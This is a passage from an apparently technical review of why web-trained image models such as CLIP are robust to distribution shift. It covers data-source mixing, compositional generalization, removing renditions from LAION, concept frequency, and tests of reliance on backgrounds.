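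They trained CLIP models with the same ResNet-50 image encoder on each source. They varied the number of examples and the length of training to get a line of points for each source, with ImageNet as the original test. On ImageNetV2, all six sources share one line. On the other shifts, the best source depends on the test. Shutterstock does best on sketches and RedCaps on ObjectNet, while LAION, CC-12M and Shutterstock all do much better than the other sources on renditions. This fits the coverage explanation, since a random sample of Shutterstock images includes many vector drawings, whereas the makers of RedCaps chose forums that mostly post photographs. However, nobody counted the drawings in each source.

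Mixing sources did not combine these strengths. Training on 7.5 million pairs each from YFCC and LAION gave a line between those for 15 million pairs from either source alone. Using all 30 million pairs gave almost the same line as the smaller mixture. As Nguyen and colleagues changed the proportions in steps, the line moved smoothly from one source's position to the other's. Training on 2.7 million pairs from each of the six sources gave less robustness on each shift than training on the best single source for that shift. Ordinary classifiers trained on mixtures of CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10 showed the same pattern, so it does not depend on captions.

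Nguyen and colleagues call this dilution. A larger mixture can still be more accurate on both tests while staying on its line, so dilution does not mean that more data makes a model worse. A developer who cannot predict the shift may also prefer the mixture, since the best source for sketches is not the best for household objects.

They also found a way to predict a mixture's line without training on the mixture. They averaged the class scores of one model trained on YFCC and one trained on LAION, then measured the accuracy of the averaged predictions. The results fell on the line of models trained on an equal mixture of the two sources. Averaging the scores of six models, each trained on a different source, likewise predicted the line of the six-source mixture.

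The match is exact for a simple linear classifier whose weights are the average of $y_ix_i$ over the training set, where $x_i$ are the inputs and $y_i=\pm1$ are the labels. For an equal mixture of two sources, these weights are halfway between the weights learned from each source alone, so the classifier's scores equal the average of the scores from the two separate classifiers.

Neural networks obey no such identity, so the agreement between the network trained on the mixture and the averaged pair is informative. Each model in the pair was trained on only one source, YFCC or LAION, so averaging them cannot remove a feature by comparing the sources. If training on the mixture had led a network to drop the features that were unstable between YFCC and LAION, it should have been more robust than the averaged pair. It was not, which favours the averaging explanation over invariance.

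Models on the same line can rely on different features, which weakens this inference. Another weakness is that LAION alone contains pages from a great many sites, so the experiment compares a varied source with a slightly more varied mixture. It cannot show what a model trained on a single environment would gain from a second. The training sets were also small by CLIP's standards. Nguyen and colleagues expect the pattern to hold at larger scale because models trained on 15 million pairs or fewer follow the same trend as OpenAI's, but they did not test mixtures of hundreds of millions of pairs.

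### Why a mixture falls between its sources

Nguyen and colleagues derive the intermediate line from a linear model. An input from the training source is $x=y\theta$ plus random noise, where the vector $\theta$ describes how the features relate to the label in that source. The original and shifted tests have vectors $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ of their own. Each also has a signal-to-noise ratio, $\rho_1$ or $\rho_2$, which is the length of its vector divided by the standard deviation of its noise. Training produces weights equal to $\theta$ plus a random error. When the number of examples $n$ and the number of dimensions $d$ are both large, accuracy on test $j$ satisfies

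$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_j)\approx\cos(\theta_j,\theta)\,\rho_j\cdot\frac{\rho}{\xi}\sqrt{\frac{n}{d}},$$

where $\rho$ is the training source's signal-to-noise ratio and $\xi$ measures the randomness of the training method. Everything after the dot is the same for both tests and cancels when one divides the second accuracy by the first, on the probit scale. The slope of the line is therefore

$$\text{slope}=\frac{\cos(\theta_2,\theta)}{\cos(\theta_1,\theta)}\cdot\frac{\rho_2}{\rho_1}.$$

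As in the model of Miller and colleagues, adding examples only moves a classifier along the line relating its accuracy on the two tests. Here, changing the data source changes the line's slope. A slope of 1 means equal accuracy on both tests, and Nguyen and colleagues call a model more robust the closer its slope is to 1.

A two-feature example shows how mixing changes the slope. The first feature is an animal's shape and the second is its background. A source has the vector $(1,s)$, where $s$ is the strength of the background's relation to the label. The vector is $(1,1)$ in the original test and $(1,-1)$ in the shifted test, where that relation is reversed. If the noise is equal in the two tests, the slope is $(1-s)/(1+s)$. The accuracies in the table assume unlimited training data and noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each feature.

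| Training data | $s$ | Slope | Original test | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly biased source | 0.8 | 0.11 | 92% | 56% |
| Weakly biased source | 0.2 | 0.67 | 88% | 78% |
| Equal mixture of these two | 0.5 | 0.33 | 91% | 67% |
| Source with the opposite bias | −0.5 | 3 | 67% | 91% |
| Equal mixture of $s=0.5$ and $s=-0.5$ | 0 | 1 | 84% | 84% |

Adding the strongly biased source to the weakly biased one lowers the score on the shifted test by 11 points. Nguyen and colleagues prove that a mixture's slope always lies between those of its sources. In this example, the slopes of the first two sources are $0.2/1.8$ and $0.8/1.2$. Mixing averages the vectors, so the mixture's slope is the sum of the numerators over the sum of the denominators, or $1.0/3.0$. This must lie between the original fractions as long as both denominators are positive, meaning that each source alone produces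 a model better than guessing on the original test.

The last two rows show that mixing sources can remove a bias entirely, not only dilute it. Sources with $s=0.5$ and $s=-0.5$ have slopes of 0.33 and 3, and their equal mixture has a slope of exactly 1. A classifier trained on the mixture ignores the background, although one trained on either source alone would use it. Mixing removes a bias only when the sources' biases oppose each other. If all the sources are biased in the same direction, the mixture is too, as in the earlier arithmetic for pooled colour.

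Even then, success depends on the proportions. With twice as many examples from the source with $s=0.5$, the mixture has $s=0.17$ and a slope of 0.71. The learner is averaging over the sources, since an invariant learner would ignore the background in any proportion.

LAION may make models robust because its compilers used CLIP to discard poorly matched captions, which has little to do with the variety of the web. Using the same theoretical model, Nguyen and colleagues prove that if an already robust model does the filtering, and examples that agree with it are more likely to stay, the expected slope moves towards that model's slope but cannot pass it. In effect, the filter mixes the robust model's direction into the data. Nguyen and colleagues offer this only as a candidate explanation, since they did not compare LAION with an unfiltered crawl.

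### More combinations at the same size

Web sources differ in so many ways that it is hard to know which of their biases oppose each other. Experiments with artificial images let researchers control this directly. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained ResNet-50 networks to name two properties of an image, such as the colour and the shape of an object. Each property had $n$ possible values, and each value appeared in training with only $k$ values of the other property. They then tested the networks on the combinations left out of training.

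With $n=3$ and $k=1$, the training set might contain only red squares, blue circles and green triangles. Colour and shape then carry the same information, so a network can name the shape correctly from the colour alone. More images of red squares cannot correct this. When Uselis and colleagues quadrupled the training data, accuracy on unseen combinations still dropped by 60% to 80%, despite near-perfect accuracy on the combinations seen in training.

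Adding combinations did help. Uselis and colleagues describe three phases as the share of combinations in the training set grows:

- Below about 10%, the networks rely on spurious features and guess on unseen combinations.
- Between 25% and 75%, the features contain enough information to identify both properties, and accuracy on unseen combinations reaches 60% to 80%.
- Above 75%, accuracy passes 90% on most of the datasets.

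In the last phase, the network's internal representation of an image is close to the sum of one vector for the colour and another for the shape. An additive code makes it easy to generalise to new combinations. For example, adding the codes for a red square and a blue circle, then subtracting the code for a red circle, gives the code for a blue square. Uselis and colleagues prove that if the code is perfectly additive and its vectors are sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are enough to classify all the others. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) argues that such a structure is also necessary. In practice, however, networks acquired the code only after seeing most of the combinations.

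These results are the best evidence so far that diversity, separately from size, can make a network stop using a spurious feature, but they do not show how. If every colour appears equally often with $k$ of the $n$ shapes, knowing the colour reduces the possible shapes from $n$ to $k$. Raising $k$ therefore both adds combinations and weakens the correlation in the pooled data, and the weakening is an averaging effect. The labels are also clean, unlike web captions, and clean labels favour pooled training. Uselis and colleagues chose each network's best checkpoint by its accuracy on the test combinations, which biases the reported numbers upward.

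Image generators show a similar pattern. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, to draw a requested shape in a requested colour. With the total fixed at 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 training images, including more of the 32 shape-colour combinations raised accuracy on the combinations left out, even though each included combination then had fewer images. Using more images per combination brought no consistent gain. Another test used about 15,000 images and varied the numbers of colours and shapes. Accuracy on unseen combinations was near 40% when each shape appeared with two colours on average and 100% when it appeared with six or more.

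Models trained on varied examples within a range did not generalize far outside it. Sethi and colleagues trained models on circles with radii of 5 to 20 pixels. The models could draw circles of 24 pixels but failed from 27, and increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images did not extend this limit by more than the noise. The models combined one pair of skills, shape and number, poorly even with broad coverage. When the training set contained 75% of the combinations, they drew the right shape in only 10% of the unseen cases.

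More diversity can also lower accuracy on the original test. In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, a 2026 comparison of image encoders, training on fewer combinations of properties raised accuracy on familiar combinations and lowered it on new ones, for every encoder and dataset. Unlike taking random subsets of a dataset, removing combinations changes the relation between the properties.

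Uselis and colleagues tabulated which adjectives occur with which nouns in a 400-million-image version of LAION and found that most pairs never appeared. Even plausible ones such as "melted apple" were rare or absent. They then trained small classifiers on the frozen features of CLIP and DINO models. These classifiers handled unseen combinations better than networks trained from scratch. They also kept improving as their own training data covered more combinations, so pretraining had supplied only part of the benefit of diversity.

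### When an added source helps and when it hurts

Some experiments with real images report clear gains from new sources, and much of the apparent conflict with dilution comes from the choice of baseline. In the two-feature example, adding the weakly biased source to the strongly biased one raises accuracy on the shifted test from 56% to 67%. The same mixture is less accurate than the weakly biased source alone, so a study that used that source as its baseline would report that diversity hurts.

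A second cause is the difference between accuracy and effective robustness. In *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*, Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024) started from 128 million web images, about two-thirds of them with non-English captions. Standard filters discard most of the non-English pairs, but many more passed after machine translation. A CLIP model trained on the filtered original and translated pairs together scored 33.6% on ImageNet and averaged 28.0% on six distribution-shift tests, compared with 31.6% and 26.0% for a model trained on the filtered original pairs alone. Both scores rose by two points, so the gap between them did not shrink. With ten times as much training, the gains were 4.2 points on ImageNet and 2.9 under shift. The extra languages made the model more accurate, but not clearly more robust than its higher accuracy would predict.

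Translation lowered accuracy when the images stayed the same, which suggests that the benefit came from the images that newly passed the filter. On photographs of common objects from around the world, accuracy in the worst-performing region rose from 68.8% to 72.5%.

How useful a source is also depends on how it relates to the test. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026), a study of vision-based driving, training under two conditions instead of one raised performance on one unfamiliar urban setting from 60.6% to 70.1%, but slightly lowered it on some settings that the model already handled well. *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?* (2021) reports that replacing some target-domain images with images from another domain made pretraining less useful, but that spreading a fixed number of ImageNet images over more classes helped up to a point.

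Developers increasingly treat the choice of data sources as a question of how much of each to include. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) uses small training runs to fit a formula that predicts a model's loss from each domain's share of the data, then uses the formula to choose the shares for large language, vision and multimodal models. According to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), adding generic data also lets a developer repeat scarce target data more times, because the generic data limits overfitting. Generic data would provide this benefit even if it removed no spurious features.

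Pooling can create a spurious feature that no source had on its own. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks to detect diseases on chest X-rays from either one or two hospital datasets, then tested them on both datasets. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among four groups, the diseased and healthy patients in each dataset. Adding the second dataset lowered worst-group accuracy in 43% of 108 cases, even though the test included images from that dataset. When they kept the total number of training images fixed, the figure was 51%.

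The proposed cause is that hospitals differ in how common a disease is. Fluid in the lungs appears in 26% of the X-rays in one dataset and 1.2% in another. Knowing the hospital doesn't help predict disease within either dataset, but it is a strong predictor in the pooled data, and networks easily recognise hospitals from artefacts in the images. In 37 of the 47 cases where worst-group accuracy fell, accuracy rose for patients whose diagnosis the hospital predicts correctly and fell for the others. A lower overall rate of disease in the pooled data might also explain some of the missed diagnoses, since the harm was more common when the added dataset had fewer diseased patients. Equalising the disease rates often helped, but not always.

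In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) found both the benefit and the harm in one set of experiments. They trained CLIP models on similarly sized datasets that combined photographs with different selections of clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and quickdraw images (rapid doodles). The table gives accuracy on sketches of a fixed group of classes.

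| Training data | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and sketches of other classes | 19.2% |
| Photographs and all the other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| Photographs, all the other styles and sketches of other classes | 28.1% |
| The same, with sketches of the tested classes added | 44.3% |

Adding other styles raised accuracy by more than ten points, even though no training images came from the sketch collection. When Kempf and colleagues added the styles one at a time, however, some slightly reduced accuracy. Adding sketches of other classes did not help, though one would expect it to. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to associate the sketch style with the classes it had seen as sketches, much as an X-ray network associates a hospital with a disease. They replaced those sketches with sketches of classes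 that were not possible answers in the test. Accuracy rose from 19.2% to 27.1% when the other training images were all photographs, and from 28.1% to 36.9% when they included all the other styles. The new sketches came from a different collection, so the classes were not the only change, but the size of the gain supports the suspicion.

The gain from other styles is compatible with coverage, because clip art and paintings resemble sketches more than photographs do. There is also some evidence of features that work across styles. Kempf and colleagues compared the most important features that CLIP models used for the same class in different styles. In models trained on more styles, the overlap was 4 points higher for sketches and 7 points higher for clip art. Quickdraw doodles were the exception. A model trained on every style recognised 50.7% of doodles from classes it had seen as doodles,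 but only 1.7% of those from other classes. Its internal processing of doodles overlapped less with its processing of the other styles, so what it had learned about the same objects from photographs and paintings helped little.

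## Experiments that remove one domain from web data

Kempf and colleagues added images in other styles to small, mostly photographic datasets. A more direct way to test the coverage explanation is to delete the images that resemble the test images from a web dataset and train a new CLIP model on the rest. If coverage explains CLIP's robustness, the new model's accuracy should fall towards that of a network trained on ImageNet. The result depends on how resemblance to the test images is defined.

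### Removing the images closest to the test

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, deleted individual images based on their similarity to test images. They measured similarity with an already trained CLIP model, whose representations reflect both a picture's subject and its style. CLIP recognised about 35% of the test sketches that had no close counterpart in LAION by this measure, and up to 69% of those with a duplicate there. About 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch had a near-duplicate in LAION, while 0.04% had one in ImageNet's training set.

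To remove this advantage, they made LAION as dissimilar to the test as ImageNet is. For each test image $t$, they found the similarity of its nearest neighbour in ImageNet's training set $D$,

$$s(t)=\max_{x\in D}\ \mathrm{sim}(t,x),$$

and deleted every LAION image whose similarity to $t$ was higher than $s(t)$. Suppose the ImageNet picture closest to a sketch of a terrier has a similarity of 0.6. Every LAION image above 0.6 then goes, probably including many other sketches of terriers.

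They applied this to LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M without repeated images, after adding ImageNet's training photographs to it. To make the dataset as distant from ImageNet-Sketch as ImageNet is, they deleted 8.3 million images, about 4% of the total. A CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 50.2% for one trained without the deletions. The trend among models trained on ImageNet predicts only about 14% for a model with the same ImageNet accuracy. Deleting 5.7 million images close to ImageNet-R lowered accuracy there from 72.9% to 69.5%. For ObjectNet they had only 266,000 images to delete, and accuracy hardly changed, so close matches do not explain CLIP's lead on that test.

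Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that other properties of the data must account for most of CLIP's robustness. They also note that their method doesn't remove every sketch. If the test image is a sketch of a dog, the method removes similar sketches of dogs but leaves sketches of other animals. Deleting all sketches would have required a nearly perfect sketch detector and a decision about whether a tattoo or a small drawing on a mug counts as a sketch.

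### Removing every rendition

Mayilvahanan and several of the same colleagues built such a detector for *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* to measure the effect of domain contamination. Domain contamination occurs when training data includes the kind of data that a test was meant to hold out, even if it includes no duplicates of test items. For example, ImageNet-Sketch is not a new domain for a model trained on a million sketches, even if none of those sketches is in the test. For language models, *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) similarly distinguishes between exact copies of test items, items with the same meaning, and other training data from the same distribution as the test.

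The researchers sorted images into three groups by texture. Natural images, mostly photographs, keep fine-grained texture. Renditions, such as sketches, paintings and clip art, have flat or simplified texture. The "ambiguous" group contains everything else, including collages, photographs of tattoos and images that mainly contain text. One annotator labelled 19,000 random images from LAION-200M and 1,000 from each of 12 test sets. Two other people relabelled 3,000 of the LAION images, and the majority label matched the original for 93% of them.

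Using 13,000 of these labels, the researchers trained several classifiers and chose one to detect natural images and another to detect renditions. They set the thresholds so that 98% of the images each classifier selected from a validation set were correct. At these strict thresholds, the classifiers found only 41% of the natural images and 35% of the renditions in that set. The researchers then ran them on LAION-200M to produce LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million, leaving out the other 127 million.

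The classifiers also help explain why the 2023 deletion reduced accuracy so little. Clear renditions made up at least 7.9% of LAION-200M and still made up 6.4% after the removal of images close to any of six test sets, so about three-quarters of them remained.

The test sets were mixed too. For example, 134 of 1,000 images from a test set of infographics were natural. The researchers therefore also used the classifiers to clean the test sets. The table gives the average accuracy of CLIP models, each trained on 57 million images, on five cleaned natural test sets and seven cleaned rendition test sets.

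| Training data | Natural tests | Rendition tests |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million images replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on renditions as the model trained on a random sample. On the original test sets the gap was smaller, 22.0% against 40.7%, presumably because some of the supposed renditions were photographs. The ratio between the two models' accuracies stayed about the same for training sets of 4 to 45 million images, so adding photographs within that range did not close the gap.

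LAION-Natural also lacks the ambiguous images, which might have helped because some of them, such as a photograph of a hand drawing an aeroplane, link drawings to the photographed world. But the two mixtures in the table also contain no ambiguous images, and they match the random sample on renditions, so renditions alone can account for the difference. A model trained on everything except clear renditions might still score well above 17.8%, but the study didn't include one.

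The random sample may contain more renditions than the classifier estimates indicate. Those estimates range from 8% to 14% of LAION-200M, depending on the threshold, but the annotator labelled 26% of the 19,000 random images as renditions. At that rate, a random sample of 57 million images would contain about 15 million renditions, which would explain why it gives nearly the same result as the mixture with 13 million.

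The experiment did not control which objects appear in each dataset. If LAION-Rendition shows the tested objects more often than LAION-Natural does, some of the gain from adding renditions came from those extra examples.

### What survives the deletion

CLIP models trained on LAION-Natural had about the same effective robustness on natural photographs as those trained on LAION-200M, based on accuracy averaged over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. But on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the effective robustness of the LAION-Natural models fell close to that of networks trained on ImageNet.

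So CLIP can recognise a chair photographed from an odd angle without training on drawings. But the result doesn't show whether invariance, averaging or coverage explains its robustness to natural shifts, because LAION-Natural still contains any photographs that could have provided coverage. A comparable test for ObjectNet would have to remove photographs of objects in unusual positions, using a classifier for viewpoint instead of texture.

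When the researchers added renditions to fixed sets of natural images, models with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given score on the rendition tests. Some of what a model learns from photographs must therefore carry over to drawings, which would not follow from the simplest version of the coverage explanation. Photographs were still an inefficient way to learn to recognise drawings, since a few renditions raised accuracy more than a much larger number of photographs did.

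### How much is left for invariance and averaging

LAION-Natural holds 57 million images from an open-ended range of websites, but models trained on it were hardly more robust to sketches than ImageNet networks. This result doesn't contradict the invariance explanation, because the theorems about invariant learning predict nothing better if texture predicts the label equally well on all the sites. That may be the case here, since the annotators separated natural images from renditions by texture, and nearly every picture in LAION-Natural therefore shows realistic fur, bark or metal.

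The reason adding renditions helps is less clear. A model might learn from them how to recognise drawings, which would be coverage, or it might learn that texture is unreliable and depend more on shape in every picture, which would be closer to invariance. Removing the images closest to ImageNet-Sketch lowered the score on that test by about 5 points, while leaving out all renditions lowered scores on seven tests by about 22 points on average. The comparison is rough because the training sets differed in size, but it suggests that most of the benefit comes from renditions that are not especially close to the test images.

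Kempf and colleagues interpret the 2023 result as showing that a model that has seen sketches of cats and photographs of dogs can combine the two to recognise a sketch of a dog. The training data must then include the style and the object, but need not include the combination. In their small-scale experiments, adding the other styles and sketches of the tested classes together improved sketch recognition. Adding the other styles alone gave a little over two-fifths of that gain, so features that work across styles could explain at most that share. They lacked the computing power to repeat the experiment on a dataset as large as LAION.

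Replacing 13 million natural images with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by only 0.7 points. The averaging explanation doesn't easily account for such a small loss. Texture is useful in photographs, so accuracy on them should suffer if renditions merely lowered the weight that a model gives to texture. A network can distinguish drawings from photographs, so it may rely on texture in photographs and on outlines in drawings, as coverage predicts. But the loss could also be small because shape is nearly as informative as texture in photographs.

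All of these conclusions concern only the boundary between images with and without realistic texture. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* predicts similar results for other domains but does not test any.

Results from Teterwak and colleagues are consistent with that prediction. They fine-tuned CLIP on some domains of a dataset and tested it on another. On PACS, which includes cartoons and sketches, the best methods averaged 97.2%, the same as a model also trained on the test domain. On pictures from wildlife cameras in unfamiliar places, the best method reached 58.5%, compared with 92.4% for a model trained on pictures from those places. Such pictures are presumably much rarer on the web than cartoons. Part of the gap may also arise because a model trained on pictures from a place can learn which animals live there.

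Deleting other domains in the same way would take a lot of computing. The 28 CLIP models for *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* took about 8,000 hours on A100 graphics processors. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) needs less because it uses unlearning, a technique that makes a trained CLIP model forget chosen domains. But testing a model that was altered to do badly on sketches doesn't reveal how well it would have recognised them if it had never seen one.

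### Concept frequency

Coverage can also fail for objects that are rare in every style. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues counted how often 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, appear in five web datasets of images and captions. They counted an image only if its caption mentioned the concept and an automatic tagger found it in the picture. They then compared these counts with the performance of 34 models that classify, retrieve or generate images.

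In every comparison, performance rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the count. If going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a concept adds ten points of accuracy, the next ten points take another 90,000 examples. The trend held for CLIP models trained without the 50 million images closest to the tests, so near-duplicates do not explain it. It also appeared in models trained on 30 million synthetic images with a different distribution of concepts, which makes it less likely that the trend arises only because rare concepts are harder to recognise.

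A concept that is rare in one web dataset is usually rare in others, so adding another web source does little to make up for the shortage. Udandarao and colleagues found correlations of 0.63 to 0.97 between the concept frequencies of four datasets, even though these differ greatly in size and filtering. They also collected test images for 290 of the rarest concepts, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. All 40 CLIP models they tested did much worse on these images than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points, although the gap was narrower for the larger models.

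Wen and colleagues found that CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet's classes depends less on class frequency than a supervised network's does, and that this dependence weakens as the training set grows. These findings are compatible with those of Udandarao and colleagues, because the dependence can hold across thousands of concepts and still be weaker for CLIP than for other models.

Results on concept frequency are weaker evidence against invariance than results from deleting renditions. A model cannot learn from invariant features alone that a particular small brown snake is called a wormsnake, so its training data has to pair the name with the picture. The frequency counts do undermine the description of CLIP's performance as "zero-shot", because CLIP has usually trained on many captioned images, which serve as labelled examples.

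CLIP can still combine concepts in new ways. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) considers only concept combinations that appear in real benchmarks but never in the pretraining data. How often the individual concepts appear in that data predicts how well CLIP generalises to the combinations. This agrees with Kempf and colleagues' account of sketches, in which the training data needs to cover the parts but need not cover their combination.

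### Distortions that the web is unlikely to contain

Another way to test coverage is to leave the training data unchanged and invent a domain that it is unlikely to contain. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, point out that the noise and blur in the older ImageNet-C test are common in web images, so a high score there no longer shows that a model can handle something new. They designed six stranger distortions, including one that rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of small pictures with matching colours, one that breaks it into bent vertical lines and one that covers it with stickers cut from other images. Photo mosaics do exist online, so the training data may include examples of at least one of the six. But by a standard measure of the distance between sets of images, the new test is considerably further from LAION than ImageNet-C is (about 70 against 40).

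The task has 16 broad classes, so guessing would score about 6%. The table gives results for a large CLIP model, trained on 2 billion LAION images and then on ImageNet, before and after further training on images with the same distortions.

| Distortion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitches | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Checkerboard of light and dark squares | 88.2% | 97.8% |
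| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |

The average before the extra training was 57%, which is hard to explain if a web-trained model can recognise only the kinds of image it has seen. Nineteen people took the same test in a laboratory. The best models roughly equalled the best person on mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, and did much better on the other three distortions. Training on the distortions raised the models' average to 88%, so coverage still made a large difference.

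Models can perform well on these images while still relying on spurious features. Li and colleagues believe that the best models succeed by using many cues at once, probably including the background. If a distortion removes one cue, such a model can still answer correctly from the others. For example, stickers may hide most of a boat, but the model can still use the water around it. Relying on water would hurt the model on a picture of a boat in a car park.

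## Tests for spurious features in web-trained vision models

To test whether web pretraining stops a model from relying on cues such as the water around a boat, researchers need pictures that break a correlation that holds across the web. The theory predicts that training on pooled data preserves a bias that all the sources share. Many standard test sets are poorly suited to testing this prediction for CLIP, because researchers designed them around the weaknesses of ImageNet networks, and ImageNet's biases may differ from the web's.

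### Animals on uncommon backgrounds

*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced CounterAnimal, a test set built around CLIP's mistakes. The researchers collected 300 to 800 recent photographs per animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings. They removed unclear pictures and labelled the backgrounds by hand, using 14 types such as snow, grass and sky. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M then classified the photographs, choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. For each animal, the easy group contains the photographs with the background on which this model was most accurate, and the hard group contains those with the background on which it was least accurate. The researchers kept only animals for which the two accuracies differed by more than five percentage points, leaving 45 animals with 7,174 easy and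 5,926 hard photographs.

The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% in trees. The table gives averages over all the animals. The models are vision transformers (ViT), labelled B, L, H, G and bigG from smallest to largest. The number after the slash is the width in pixels of the patches the model divides an image into.

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Gap (points) |
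|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, used to choose the groups | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| ViT-B/16, trained on labels | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |

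The gap in the first row is exaggerated because the groups were chosen using one model's mistakes, including those it made by chance. But every CLIP model that Wang and colleagues highlight in their main results has a gap, so the groups capture something these models have in common.

Wang and colleagues concluded from the ImageNet model's smaller gap that CLIP models do not always generalise better than ImageNet models. The comparison also depends on how the groups are chosen. When they repeated the procedure using an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 to choose the groups, the gap for the ImageNet ViT-B/16 rose from 10.0 to 18.4 points. For CLIP models of the same architecture, it went from 16.5 to 17.1 with OpenAI's data and from 20.0 to 16.5 with LAION-2B. Neither version shows which kind of training is more robust, since each is harder on the kind of model used to choose its groups. Still, these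 CLIP models lost at least 16 points on both versions.

If the gaps come from biases in web data, the easy backgrounds should be the more common ones online. For 44 of the animals, Wang and colleagues examined the 100 images in LAION-5B that a search tool matched most closely to the animal's name. The easy background was more frequent for 36 of the 44. Among the polar bears, for example, 17 were on snow and one was on grass. These results fit the prediction, though the counts are small and the search tool may favour typical scenes.

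Wang and colleagues also dispute the idea that CLIP's contrastive loss protects it. They use the same kind of linear model as Xue and colleagues, but with a background of strength $\mu$ instead of 1. When the background is misleading, their formula gives an accuracy of about

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{3-2\mu}{2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve below the given value. At $\mu=1$ this is 69%, as in the earlier example of the cow. It falls to 50% at $\mu=1.5$ and 31% at $\mu=2$. The two papers therefore differ mainly in how strong they assume the background to be.

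An experiment by Wang and colleagues supports the more pessimistic assumption. They further trained OpenAI's CLIP on pictures of nine kinds of object, and 80% of the pictures of each kind had the same background colour. On pictures with other background colours, accuracy fell from 71.2% to 21.0% when the training captions named only the object, and to 1.7% when they also named the background colour. Ordinary supervised training reduced accuracy to 1.3%.

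### Background or difficulty

Photographs of a species on two backgrounds can also differ in how the animal itself looks. Arctic foxes are white in winter and brown in summer, so a fox on grass often looks different from one on snow. The model used to choose the groups recognised 67.5% of arctic foxes on snow and 26.1% on grass, although the LAION search found slightly more arctic foxes on grass than on snow. Fur colour may explain more of this gap than the background does.

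Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, tested how much of the gap between the easy and hard groups remains without the background. They used a segmentation model, which outlines the objects in a picture, to replace everything around the animal with grey, then cropped the picture to the animal and enlarged it. For CLIP ViT-L/14, the gap fell from 15.0 points to 8.5 when they used the correct label to choose which outlined object was the animal, and to 8.8 when they chose without the label.

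More than half of the gap therefore has some cause other than the background. The background may not explain all of the 6.5 points that disappeared either, because cropping also makes distant animals larger. Rubinstein and colleagues report a much smaller reduction, from 17.0 to 15.2 points, for AlphaCLIP, a variant that receives the outline as an extra input. This result is less informative because AlphaCLIP receives the whole picture and can still use the background.

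In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) attribute even less of the gap to backgrounds. Their method groups similar patches of an image, prevents CLIP from using each group in turn, and measures how much the match between the image and a class name falls. This gives a map of the regions that support the model's answer. If the map for a wrong answer lies mainly on the background, they count the error as background-driven.

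On CounterAnimal, CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Background-driven errors made up 6.23% of the errors in the easy group and 7.26% in the hard group, or about 2.0% and 3.4% of the photographs in each group. By this count, the background explains only about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap. Confusions between similar-looking classes, such as jaguars and cheetahs, made up 60.4% of the errors. Agarwal and colleagues also point to differences in pose, such as between the flamingos in water in the easy group and those against the sky in the hard group.

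This method can miss errors caused by the absence of a helpful background. Suppose a bear's shape and fur add 2.0 to the score for "polar bear" and 2.5 to the score for another white animal, and snow adds 1.0 to the score for "polar bear". The model is then right on snow, by 3.0 to 2.5, and wrong on grass, by 2.0 to 2.5. The map would assign the error to the foreground because all the support for the wrong answer comes from the animal, even though the model identifies the bear correctly only when there is snow. Removing the background detects this kind of reliance, which may be why Rubinstein and colleagues found a larger effect.

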